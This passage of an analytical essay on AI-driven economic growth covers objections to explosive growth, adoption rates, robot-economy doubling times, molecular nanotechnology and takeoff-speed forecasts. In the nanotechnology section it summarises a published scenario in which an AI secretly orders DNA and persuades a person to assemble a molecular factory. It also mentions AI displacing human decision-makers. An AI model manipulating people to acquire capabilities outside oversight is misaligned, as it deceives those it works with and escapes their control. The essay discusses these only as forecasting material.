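Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to answer the objection that automation will be too gradual for explosive growth. They argue that if full automation is possible, explosive growth is hard to avoid as automation nears completion. They also think automation is unlikely to take more than 30 or 40 years after AI starts to affect the economy noticeably.

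Their argument assumes that the last tasks are automated about as quickly as the first, but Jones and Tonetti's figures show automation slowing. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over almost 0.9% of all tasks a year between 1950 and 1975, but only about 0.4% a year after 2000. The share left to people has shrunk by a fairly steady 1.7% of itself each year. If that continued, the formula behind the table would give steady growth of about 3.5% a year, with no explosion at the end.

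So the argument depends on whether AI will break this pattern. Past machines did one task each, and engineers had to design a new machine for each remaining task, starting with the easiest. An AI that learned new jobs as people do could take over many of the remaining tasks at about the same time. But if every remaining task needed its own data, hardware and years of testing, the old pattern would be more likely to continue.

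### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu also explain why explosive growth might happen even without new technology. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match one human worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that could add workers at that price would grow by 30% a year if it invested about a fifth of its output, which many countries already do.

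The result is sensitive to the price. If matching a worker took ten times as much computing, which is also plausible, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The $15,000 also leaves out robots, so the calculation applies better to desk work than to factory work. But hardware prices have been falling, so the argument gets stronger the later such AI arrives.

They then weigh nine objections, giving each a verbal rating that corresponds to a range of probabilities.

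| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% | Only lasting, global coordination would be enough |
| Land, energy or new capital runs short | 10–33% | Output could grow about a hundredfold before land or energy ran out |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | The last tasks bring the largest gains |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33% | It would have to stay out of a large share of tasks |
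| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Statistical agencies would adapt |
| New ideas become too hard to find | 1–10% | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% | This probably covers only 5–10% of tasks |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None could replace human labour in general |
| Physics limits growth | 1–10% | The economy is still very far from those limits |

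The second objection has some support from history. Growth became roughly 30 times faster before slower population growth became a bottleneck. A simple statistical rule applied to that record gives about a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu lower this figure because they looked for such a bottleneck and found none that seemed tight enough to prevent that speedup. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and 15% in single years, so 30% would be only twice its fastest annual rate.

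Overall, they rate explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (33% to 66% on their scale) if AI can do nearly all human work. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%, and most of that range is below their estimate of 50%. They respond that the objections tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if AI were very good at solving problems, it would find ways around several bottlenecks at once. That seems right, but nobody has measured how strongly the objections are linked, so the 50% estimate is a considered guess.

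### Regulation and political choice

Governments could restrict large training runs, use copyright law to keep data from AI companies, or require a human to supervise AI in hospitals and courtrooms. A supervision rule would create a weak link by law. If the rest of the economy depended on the supervised task, the rule could hold back output even if AI did the task perfectly.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because AI could be worth many times today's entire economy and would give a military advantage. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and people out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws.

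Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are a better comparison than nuclear power, because countries have kept acquiring them despite arms control. Nuclear weapons show how hard it is to stop other countries from getting a technology they want, but they are weaker evidence about whether a country will decide not to use one. Nuclear power is a closer precedent for that, since governments have restricted it heavily despite its value.

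Competition between states is the strongest reason to doubt that a ban would hold. If a country with 5% of world output allowed full automation and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 2%, it would be producing more than the rest of the world combined after eight years. Other governments would see this coming and have to follow, stop that country or accept its dominance.

A ban needn't cover every country at first, though. The most advanced AI needs huge data centres, which are easy to find, and only a few states have them. An agreement among those states could slow AI development for some years. It would get harder to enforce as better algorithms and cheaper chips lowered the cost of advanced AI, and enforcement might eventually require intrusive surveillance.

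Governments and companies might also hold back on automation out of self-interest. *Alignment* is the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. If it remained unsolved, a company that put AI in charge of its factories might lose more from accidents than it saved on wages. In that case, it would keep people involved in important decisions even if no treaty required it. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as a separate objection, and say that unsolved alignment could prevent explosive growth if it kept AI out of a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity was about a third.

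### Slow adoption and AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread as other important technologies have. In his conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan compared AI to the internet. Running a company without the internet would now be absurd, but companies adopted it gradually and had time to adjust. He expects AI to transform the economy over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies.

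One of his reasons is that a job is a bundle of tasks, so when AI takes over some of them, the job changes to focus on the others. He also doubts that AI could suddenly become superhuman at running companies, because success in business depends on an advantage over rivals, who would have the same AI.

Competition also makes it hard for companies to adopt AI slowly, as Cotra and Narayanan discussed. If one company lets AI make its strategic decisions and does better as a result, the others may have to do the same, until their chief executives are only nominally in charge. Narayanan agreed that the world is heading that way, but not that it will get there soon.

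Cotra also argued that AI could have large effects long before it takes over the last human job. Cautious hospitals and law firms could delay full automation for a long time, but they couldn't delay AI's use by criminals, or by AI companies that used it mainly to improve AI. If most of the early gains stayed inside those companies, the rest of the economy might change little until AI had become far more capable. Charles Jones adds that weak links could make harm come sooner even while they delay the benefits, since damaging one link can break a whole chain.

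An industrial explosion depends most on AI adoption in the sectors that produce machines, energy and buildings. Schools and courts could take fifty years to adopt AI without slowing the construction of robot factories much. Meanwhile, GDP might grow slowly because of Baumol's cost disease, even as steel and electricity output doubled every few years. So evidence that the average company is slow to adopt AI would count more strongly against explosive GDP growth than against an industrial explosion.

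Narayanan said he would be much less confident in gradual change if records from inside AI companies showed AI systems working at the level of team leaders, handling procurement and moving large sums of money.

### Would people want the output?

Some things are valuable because a person does them. Computers play better chess than any human, but people still pay to watch human grandmasters. Many may also prefer a human therapist or teacher, however good the AI is. If people spent most of their growing incomes on such services, the supply of human time would limit GDP.

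Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how strong this preference would have to be to keep growth slow. Suppose people insisted on humans for a quarter of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was one third. If everything else became unlimited and workers moved to the human-only tasks, output could still rise eightfold. With numbers they consider more realistic, 5–10% of tasks and an elasticity of 0.7, it could rise a thousandfold or more.

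They say the first case would be enough for explosive growth if it took less than a decade. But an eightfold rise over ten years averages only 23% a year, so by their own definition it would have to take less than eight years. A strong preference for human services could therefore prevent explosive GDP growth if automation took a decade or two.

A preference for human work would do much less to prevent growth in things that people don't buy for the human touch. Buyers of copper wire don't care whether a person made it, and a government that wants more weapons than its neighbour won't care who builds them. Production of chips, energy and military equipment could grow explosively while consumers spent their money on concerts and massages. AIs might also come to own property and buy things themselves, and then human tastes would no longer decide what the economy produced.

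### Task gains and output in 2026

AI has become far better at some tasks in the past few years, but the effects on what companies produce have been much smaller. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads hadn't risen to match. These figures are consistent with the rest of the work being a bottleneck. If coding took about 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast while the rest didn't speed up, the whole process would become 1.3 times as fast.

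Profits show a similar gap. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Adoption is also far from complete. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok.

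Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how this looks for one worker. AI had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, but its economic effects were still muted. The author gave AI agents three tasks from his own work. They built a website for an economic model that gave wrong results, wrote an article with so many small errors that he would rather have started again, and made up footnotes when copying an article to another site. He thought there was about an even chance that AI would become able to do each task between late 2027 and early 2029, but he expected to keep his job for some years after that by moving to tasks AI still couldn't do.

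Productivity gains from AI may be starting to show up in national statistics. Imas originally wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in individual studies weren't yet visible in aggregate figures. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he wrote that he could see signs of them.

All this is good evidence that weak links are real and that partial automation can make people much faster at a task without raising output much. It is weak evidence about full automation, because the gap between coding and releases exists only while people still do the other steps, such as choosing what to build, testing it and finding customers. If AI could do those too, we couldn't use that gap to predict how fast output would grow.

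The figures are still relevant to how soon full automation might arrive. If companies take years to profit from AI that already writes most of their code, they may also take years to hand over harder jobs. Someone who expects full automation by the early 2030s should expect releases and profits to start catching up with coding activity soon. If coding activity keeps rising fast for several more years while releases barely increase, that would be a reason to expect the remaining human tasks to last much longer.

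## Why is nanotechnology placed after the robot economy?

Binder estimates that a fully automated industry could double about once a year if factories keep their present methods. But he expects AI researchers to invent better methods within a few doublings, because they would by then vastly outnumber human researchers.

Davidson and Hadshar put nanotechnology at the end of this process, after large machines have reached their limits. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call this last phase "atomically precise manufacturing" and discuss whether industry could eventually double every week. Others think a superintelligent AI could go straight to building molecular machines in an ordinary laboratory.

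### Faster growth without new inventions

Factories today save on labour because workers are expensive, and they buy durable equipment because interest rates are low. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, Binder asks how fast industry could grow if it chose its methods for a world where robots do the work at about 8% of present wages. He considers four changes:

- Firms stop paying for things that only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments.
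- AI manages every factory about as well as the best ones. A factory at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50% more from the same inputs than an average one, but Binder thinks only a third of the gap comes from things AI could fix.
- Builders choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years spends most of its life as a negligible part of the capital stock.
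- Factories use more labour and less machinery.

Some old methods would also become attractive again. For each tonne of steel, a mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery. Binder lets some industries choose the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. The table gives his results for an economy that reinvests everything, with construction as fast as he thinks AI could make it.

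| Methods | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods without the costs of human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| All four changes | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| Old and new methods mixed, with the first three changes | 1.69–1.84 | about 5 months |

His central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, and he thinks existing or past methods can't make it much shorter. The first row is the most secure, since a factory without people doesn't need an office block. The last row depends on comparing goods made seventy years apart, which Binder could do for only 97 of his 398 industries.

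### How experience shortens the doubling time

To grow faster, industry would need better technology. If improvements halve the cost of making a robot, the same resources can make twice as many robots, and the growth rate doubles.

Costs tend to fall as an industry makes more of something, a relationship called an *experience curve*. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before the cost halves. It takes about 3 doublings for the whole economy, 1 to 2.5 for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy. Computer chips are a well-known exception, at only 0.2. The investment firm ARK Invest gives a figure of 1 for robots but doesn't provide the data behind it.

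Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year, then each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. The fourth takes six months and the seventh takes three months.

They then ask how far this could go before the Earth ran out of room for robots. They expect energy to be the limit:

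1. The Earth receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight.
2. If robots could use 5% of it, they would have 10^16 watts.
3. A robot as efficient as a human body would need 100 watts, so there could be 10^14 robots, or about 12,000 for every person alive.
4. Manufacturers have made fewer than 10^5 humanoids so far, so the number could grow by nine orders of magnitude, or about 30 doublings.

If *b* doublings of robot numbers double the growth rate, a billion times as many robots raise it by a factor of 10^(9/*b*). Starting from a doubling time of one year, this gives:

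| Doublings needed to double the growth rate (*b*) | Final doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 9 hours |
| 5 | 6 days |
| 10 | 6.5 weeks |

Davidson and Hadshar calculate the first three rows. The fourth row uses the slowest learning rate in their data for chemicals, energy and farming. With *b* = 3, the whole expansion from 100,000 robots to 100 trillion would take just under five years.

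The curve can't hold over that distance, because no factory could double the world's robots in 0.03 seconds. It must flatten somewhere, but experience curves don't show where. Even a modest error in *b* changes the answer enormously.

The starting point matters almost as much. Humanoids can multiply a billionfold because hardly any exist. The world already uses about 18 terawatts of power, so energy supply could grow only about 550-fold before reaching 10^16 watts. With *b* = 3, a 550-fold expansion shortens a one-year doubling time to about six weeks, compared with nine hours for the robots. Robots couldn't keep doubling every nine hours if the power stations that ran them took six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower learning in factories, machines or infrastructure could hold back the rest.

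Delays would also limit how much cheaper capital speeds up growth. Binder shows in Part 3 that the gain is small once construction takes about as long as a doubling. If capital became a thousand times as productive but always took a month to install, the doubling time would fall from about a year to about a week. Without the delay, it would fall to nine hours.

It is also unclear how much of the past fall in costs came from production itself, because industries that made more also had years of research and better materials from their suppliers. An economy that doubled every few days would leave very little time to learn from one generation of machines before building the next.

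The one-to-five estimate is a reasonable guide to the first few doublings. The table gives much weaker support for predictions of doubling times of days or hours, which need an argument from physics.

### The energy needed to build a power supply

Binder makes part of that argument in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*. A power supply can't grow faster than it produces the energy to build more of itself. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its *energy payback time* is ten days. If all the energy from old and new panels went into making more, their number would double in about seven days at best.

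No technology can ever turn raw materials into useful ones with less energy than the minimum set by thermodynamics. Extracting iron from ore, for example, requires breaking the bonds between iron and oxygen. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have hardly reduced that. Faster growth therefore has to come mostly from using less material.

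Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for decades. Binder designs a panel that lasts one year. It is a thin plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. The batteries use iron ore, and aluminium cables carry the power 1,000 kilometres. The table shows the system's shortest possible doubling time as he counts more of what is needed to build it.

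| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, batteries and cables | 7 days |
| The same, plus time to make and install them | 9 days |
| The same, plus energy and time to build the factories | 16 days |

The factories matter because building them takes resources, and a fast-growing economy has little time to spread those resources over the factories' output. A cell for smelting aluminium has to run for about 16 days before the energy in its output equals the energy that went into building it. Those 16 days matter little if the cell runs for years, but in an economy that doubles every two weeks, most cells are only a few weeks old. Across four designs, Binder gets minimum doubling times of ten days to a month, even if materials spend up to twelve days in transit at each step.

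These are limits on the power supply alone. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder says they could slow growth more, but he finds them harder to analyse from first principles. The design also depends on a battery catalyst that has run for only hundreds of hours in tests, and Binder had an AI model estimate how long each factory would take to build. An error in any one component wouldn't change the result much, because the energy required is spread over many. The calculation is good evidence that a power supply that doubles within weeks is physically possible. That is much faster than present technology, but much slower than the nine hours in the experience-curve table.

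### Why small machines copy themselves faster

A machine shrunk to a tenth of its size in every dimension has a thousandth of the mass. If its parts still move at the same speed, it can take in a hundredth as much material per second, because its openings have a hundredth of the area. It can therefore process its own mass of material in a tenth of the time. Forethought similarly notes that small objects have more surface area relative to their mass.

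An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* estimated that a full-sized machine shop that builds copies of itself would double in about a year. Running it around the clock, using shorter-lived equipment and making everything five times smaller cut the doubling time to about five weeks. Shrinking the machines contributed the most. He stopped at a factor of five because some equipment, including ovens and electric motors, doesn't benefit from shrinking in the same way. Tiny products may have little use, but a tiny economy could multiply first and build full-sized goods later.

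Living things show that small replicators can be very fast:

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it demonstrates | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some bacteria | Hours | A microscopic chemical factory can copy all its own parts | Build large, strong structures |
| Fruit flies | Days | An animal with a brain, senses and muscles can multiply this fast | Exert much force or follow complicated plans |
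| Rats | About six weeks | So can a stronger and more intelligent animal | Smelt metal, make chips or build power stations |

Davidson and Hadshar prefer the animals as a guide because machines that rebuild an economy must respond to their surroundings in complicated ways. But they also suggest that AIs elsewhere could send the machines instructions, in which case the machines wouldn't need much of a brain. They treat days or weeks as the shortest time in which the number of robots could eventually double. A bigger problem with using these organisms as a guide is that none of them makes the things an economy needs. Humans are the only animals that have built an industrial economy, and human populations take decades to double.

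Bacteria, flies and rats also feed on material that other organisms have made, whereas machines that start from ore have to supply the energy to refine it. A reader of Forethought's paper gave duckweed as a better example, because it lives on sunlight and can double in a day or two. He concluded that nothing in physics requires a solar panel to take a year to generate the energy used to make it. Binder's design supports this conclusion. But plants and algae don't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances, and Binder doubts that anything like them could power a real economy.

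Crowding slows small replicators too. Bacteria multiply quickly when each one is surrounded by nutrients, but in a thick colony, those in the middle run short of food and growth continues mainly at the edge. In a mass of tiny machines, those in the middle would similarly have trouble getting sunlight and raw materials and shedding waste heat.

Nanotechnology might combine the speed of bacteria with the materials of industry, but it would still need power. Binder argues that a nanotechnological economy that stored energy overnight and sent it across a country would have the same overhead as his solar grid, so it would still take weeks to double. If the machines did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. Even so, nanotechnology could double much faster than robot factories, which might take months.

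### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

In a 1981 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a way to build such machines. Cells already contain ribosomes, molecular machines that follow genetic instructions to assemble proteins. Drexler suggested that chemists design new proteins as simple machine parts, then use machines made from those parts to build better ones from tougher materials.

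Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers" that would position reactive molecules so that they bonded at chosen places. Assemblers that could build a wide range of structures could also build other assemblers. *Nanosystems* (1992) analyzed molecular bearings, gears and factories in technical detail. Drexler calculated that a one-kilogram factory could make about a kilogram of products an hour. If it could make all its own parts, it could double in roughly an hour, provided that something else supplied the electricity and refined chemicals. Binder's limits concern the wider system that includes those supplies, so the two estimates are compatible.

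Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction involves many atoms moving together, and controlling them all would take many tiny "fingers". He said the fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In an exchange published by *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, he pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do this but asked what it would make. He said that enzymes as we know them work in water, and that no machine limited to that chemistry could build in steel or silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would use neither enzymes nor water. They would hold molecules mechanically and bring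 them together in the right place. Smalley didn't think that pushing two molecules together was enough to make them react as intended.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because ribosomes are molecular machines that assemble complex products from instructions. But ribosomes make proteins in water, which doesn't prove that a machine could assemble diamond or metal with equal precision, as his more ambitious designs require. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the idea and said that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems could perform, how fast they would be or how many errors they would make.

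The feasibility of atomically precise manufacturing was still a topic when Open Philanthropy (2015), the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, interviewed Drexler as part of an investigation into the technology. Dario Amodei, then Open Philanthropy's scientific adviser, took part.

### What chemists can build

Protein design, the first step in Drexler's 1981 plan, has gone well. In 2003, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. AI has since made design much faster. In 2022, Baker's laboratory reported proteins that assemble themselves into an axle inside a ring. The axle and ring could sit in several positions relative to each other, but the device had no motor to turn them in a chosen direction. Researchers still usually make many candidate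 proteins and test which ones work.

Machines that build other molecules are at an earlier stage. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported an artificial machine that moves along a molecular track, picks up amino acids and joins them in order. It took about twelve hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds 15 to 20 a second. In 1989, IBM researchers used the tip of a scanning probe microscope to write the company's name in 35 xenon atoms, but placing atoms one at a time is far too slow for manufacturing.

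None of these devices makes a copy of itself. To make something that does, researchers have had to start from living cells, which are also hard to design. In 2016, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes. The team's first attempts to design a minimal set of genes from existing knowledge didn't produce a living cell, and it succeeded only after several rounds of building and testing. It still didn't know what 149 of the genes did.

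Chemists can design many molecular parts, but they are much less able to design a complete system that builds things and copies itself. Forty years of slow progress towards Drexler's goal suggests that people haven't found an easy route, but it isn't strong evidence that the goal is impossible, since few researchers have worked on it directly.

### Can design replace trial and error?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the fast route. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that nanotechnology is the standard example of what their suddenly superintelligent AI could do. Yudkowsky sketched one possible path in a 2022 essay, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make biological molecules to order and persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture forms a simple molecular factory, which builds more advanced machines.

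In Cotra's own version, AIs direct laboratory work on small, partly biological replicators. This involves more experiments but still doesn't require an industrial explosion first.

Some people have imagined nanotechnology arriving before a robot economy, even without superintelligence. *A conversation with Chris Phoenix* (Beckstead, 2014) describes two ways this might happen. A government could develop it in a secret project like the one that built the atomic bomb, or hobbyists and academics could develop it gradually in public.

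Davidson and Hadshar are less committed to the order of their three stages than their diagram might suggest. They say growth could be faster from the start if AI quickly developed advanced nanotechnology without an industrial explosion. But they think some technologies might not advance faster until industry is large enough to supply the infrastructure for experiments.

Both sides can accept Drexler's physics but disagree about how far design can replace trial and error. Suppose a molecular factory has 100 essential parts, and each design has a 90% chance of working. The chance that all 100 work the first time is about 0.003%. But if an AI orders three independent designs for every part and tests them all at once, the chance of finding a working version of every part is about 90%. Better design and a modest amount of parallel testing could therefore produce a full set of working parts in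 a few weeks.

Faults that appear only when the parts work together take longer, because researchers have to fix one before they can find the next. Drexler's plan also uses each generation of machines to build the next. If it took 20 generations, with ten two-week rounds of testing for each, development would take almost eight years. An AI that needed only two rounds per generation could finish in about a year and a half. In one of Binder's transition scenarios, energy production first doubles after 4.3 years, well after the faster project would finish. Industry would have doubled more than twice by the time the slower project finished.

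These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a larger industry would shorten only some kinds of delay. It could supply more laboratories, microscopes and chips for simulations, so researchers could run more experiments at once. It could do little to speed up a long series of experiments in which each depended on the last. In that case, nanotechnology might arrive after the robot economy because the experiments took a long time, even if the robots contributed little to it.

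AlphaFold's success at predicting protein shapes is some evidence for the fast side, but AlphaFold learned from a collection of measurements, and no similar collection exists for artificial molecular factories. The 473-gene bacterium is evidence for the slow side, since its designers knew more about bacteria than anyone knows about Drexler's machines and still had to find the missing genes by experiment. A superintelligent AI might have learned more from the same failures than these human designers did, but nobody has a good way to measure how much more.

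Nanotechnology seems more likely to come after the robot economy if AI stays near the level of the best human experts for several years. Such AIs could run factories with known methods while molecular machines remained a difficult research project. The order is much less certain if AI goes from expert level to vastly superhuman within about a year, because factories would have barely begun to multiply when an AI became capable of trying to develop nanotechnology without a robot economy first.

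## How are forecasts of takeoff speed built?

Published forecasts of takeoff speed range from a few months to several decades. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, but some arises because forecasters measure different intervals.

Forecasters who agree about how fast AI will improve can still report different takeoff speeds, because they measure takeoff between different milestones. Suppose three forecasters all expect AI to be able to do 20% of cognitive work in 2027, all coding in 2029 and all cognitive work in 2031, with superintelligence following in 2032. The first measures takeoff from 20% to 100% of cognitive work and gets four years. The second measures from the automation of coding to superintelligence and gets three years. The third measures from the point when AI can do all cognitive work to superintelligence and gets one year.

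Cotra warns on Planned Obsolescence that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, a small change in the definition of "powerful" can easily double or triple their median forecast.

### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could readily automate all of them. He weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020. At the starting point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, which is a fifth of the roughly $50 trillion that labour earns out of the world's $100 trillion. Davidson says the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. He thought a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and that AI might already have transformed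 the economy by 50%.

His method is to estimate a distance and divide it by a speed. The distance is how much more *effective compute* it takes to train an AI that can do every cognitive task than one that can do a fifth of them. Effective compute is the product of three things:

effective compute = quality of software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Davidson's best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. With people doing all the research, he expects effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by 0.4 once the largest training run can't take a larger share of the world's AI chips. The average is about 0.5 a year, so crossing the distance takes eight years.

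He then replaces this simple division with a simulation, in which partly automated research speeds up progress in software and chips, and a richer economy spends more on both. The table shows how his estimate changes.

| Version of the model | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple division, no automation | 8 years |
| Simulation with more bottlenecks, no automation | 12 years |
| The same, with partial automation | 5 years |
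| Median of many simulations with different inputs | 3 years |

The last row is lower partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. If human-level AI needs little compute, the gap can't be very large. In some simulations, AI research is also easier to automate than other work.

Takeoff lasts 0.8 to 12.5 years in the central 80% of simulations. Davidson's personal range was wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, because the model left out sudden breakthroughs and delays in training and using new AI. He also expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do all cognitive tasks, so the report gives two very different takeoff speeds. A third, for tasks in AI research alone, has a median of 4.3 years in the same simulations. AI reaches 20% of those tasks earlier, when progress is still slower.

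The size of the gap affects the forecast more than anything else, but estimates of it rest on little evidence. At half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of one order of magnitude would take two years to cross, and a gap of eight would take sixteen.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. The model's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have since improved faster than the earlier model projected, and updating it for this moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Readers can try other inputs on the website described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

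### Human work divided by a speed-up

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Several research supplements accompany it. In one of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate how long it would take to get from AI that outperforms the best human coders to superintelligence. They split this into three stages and ask two questions about each:

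1. How long would the company's human researchers need to reach the next milestone if they couldn't use AI to help and got no more chips?
2. How many times faster would research go with the AI that the company has by then?

The length of each stage is the time it would take without the speed-up, divided by the speed-up. The speed-up increases during each stage, so the calculation uses a value between those at the start and the end.

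| Stage | Human-only time (median) | Speed-up, start to end | Forecast time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no wait at all | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at everything | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

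In the second stage, for example, nineteen years of human work would take about nine months at a constant speed-up of 25. It takes under four months because the speed-up rises tenfold during the stage.

Kokotajlo and Lifland derive the 19 years by assuming that people would need ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match its best one. Cumulative research would grow by 50%, from 10 years to 15. They define the superintelligent researcher as twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median, so reaching it takes two more 50% increases. That makes 15 × 1.5², or about 34 years of research, which is 19 more than the 15 needed to match the best human. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years.

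They tried three methods to estimate the speed-up of 25. The first multiplied guesses about the separate ways in which such AIs would save time and gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. The other two relied on surveys and gave 26 and 24. Both of these calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, which makes their agreement less reassuring. That factor comes from a survey of eight acquaintances who were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

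Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted four professional forecasters, who expected the first stage to take 0.55 years, nearly twice as long as the pair's own estimate. Three of the four estimated one year for the second stage, more than three times the pair's figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast now carries a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### Why median times don't add up

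The three medians in the table sum to 0.76 years, or about nine months, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the whole period is about thirteen months, from March 2027 to April 2028. An invented example shows how both figures can be right.

Suppose a takeoff has three stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking six. The median for each stage is one year, so the medians sum to three years. But the takeoff lasts three years only if all three stages are quick. If the stages are independent, the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so at least one stage will probably be slow.

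| Total time | Independent stages | Stages all quick or all slow together | Independent, and one stage has a 10% chance of never happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 22% | 60% | 19% |
| 8 years | 43% | 0% | 39% |
| 13 years | 29% | 0% | 26% |
| 18 years | 6% | 40% | 6% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| **Median** | **8 years** | **3 years** | **8 years** |

If the stages are independent, the median total time is eight years, almost three times the sum of the stage medians. Averages do add up, whether or not the stages are independent, so each stage averages three years and the total averages nine.

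In practice, some of the same causes would affect every stage. If AI researchers can't make much progress without more chips, for example, that would probably slow all of them. The third column shows an extreme case in which one quick stage guarantees that the others are quick too. The stages' medians then add up to the median for the whole takeoff, but the chance of an 18-year takeoff rises from 6% to 40%. So a forecaster who ignores the connection between stages will underestimate the chances of both a very fast takeoff and a very slow one.

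The last column adds a small chance that one stage never happens. The median is still eight years, but the average is now infinite, and there is no date by which the takeoff is 95% likely to be over. If each of the three stages had an independent 10% chance of never happening, there would be a 27% chance that the takeoff never finishes, and the median would rise to thirteen years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast has all three features. Its stages are skewed towards long delays, and the human-only times underlying the first two have a correlation of 0.8. It also has a long tail, with an 80% range for superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. This is largely because they assume that the company never gets more compute for training, so if software improvements stopped, nothing else in the model would keep AI progressing.

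### Criticism of the AI 2027 models

The takeoff forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A companion supplement, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, estimates that date and attracted much of the criticism. It extrapolates AI's *time horizon*, the length of coding task that an AI completes at a chosen success rate, here 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The supplement gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last.

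This assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum drew attention to the rate at which the doubling times shrink.

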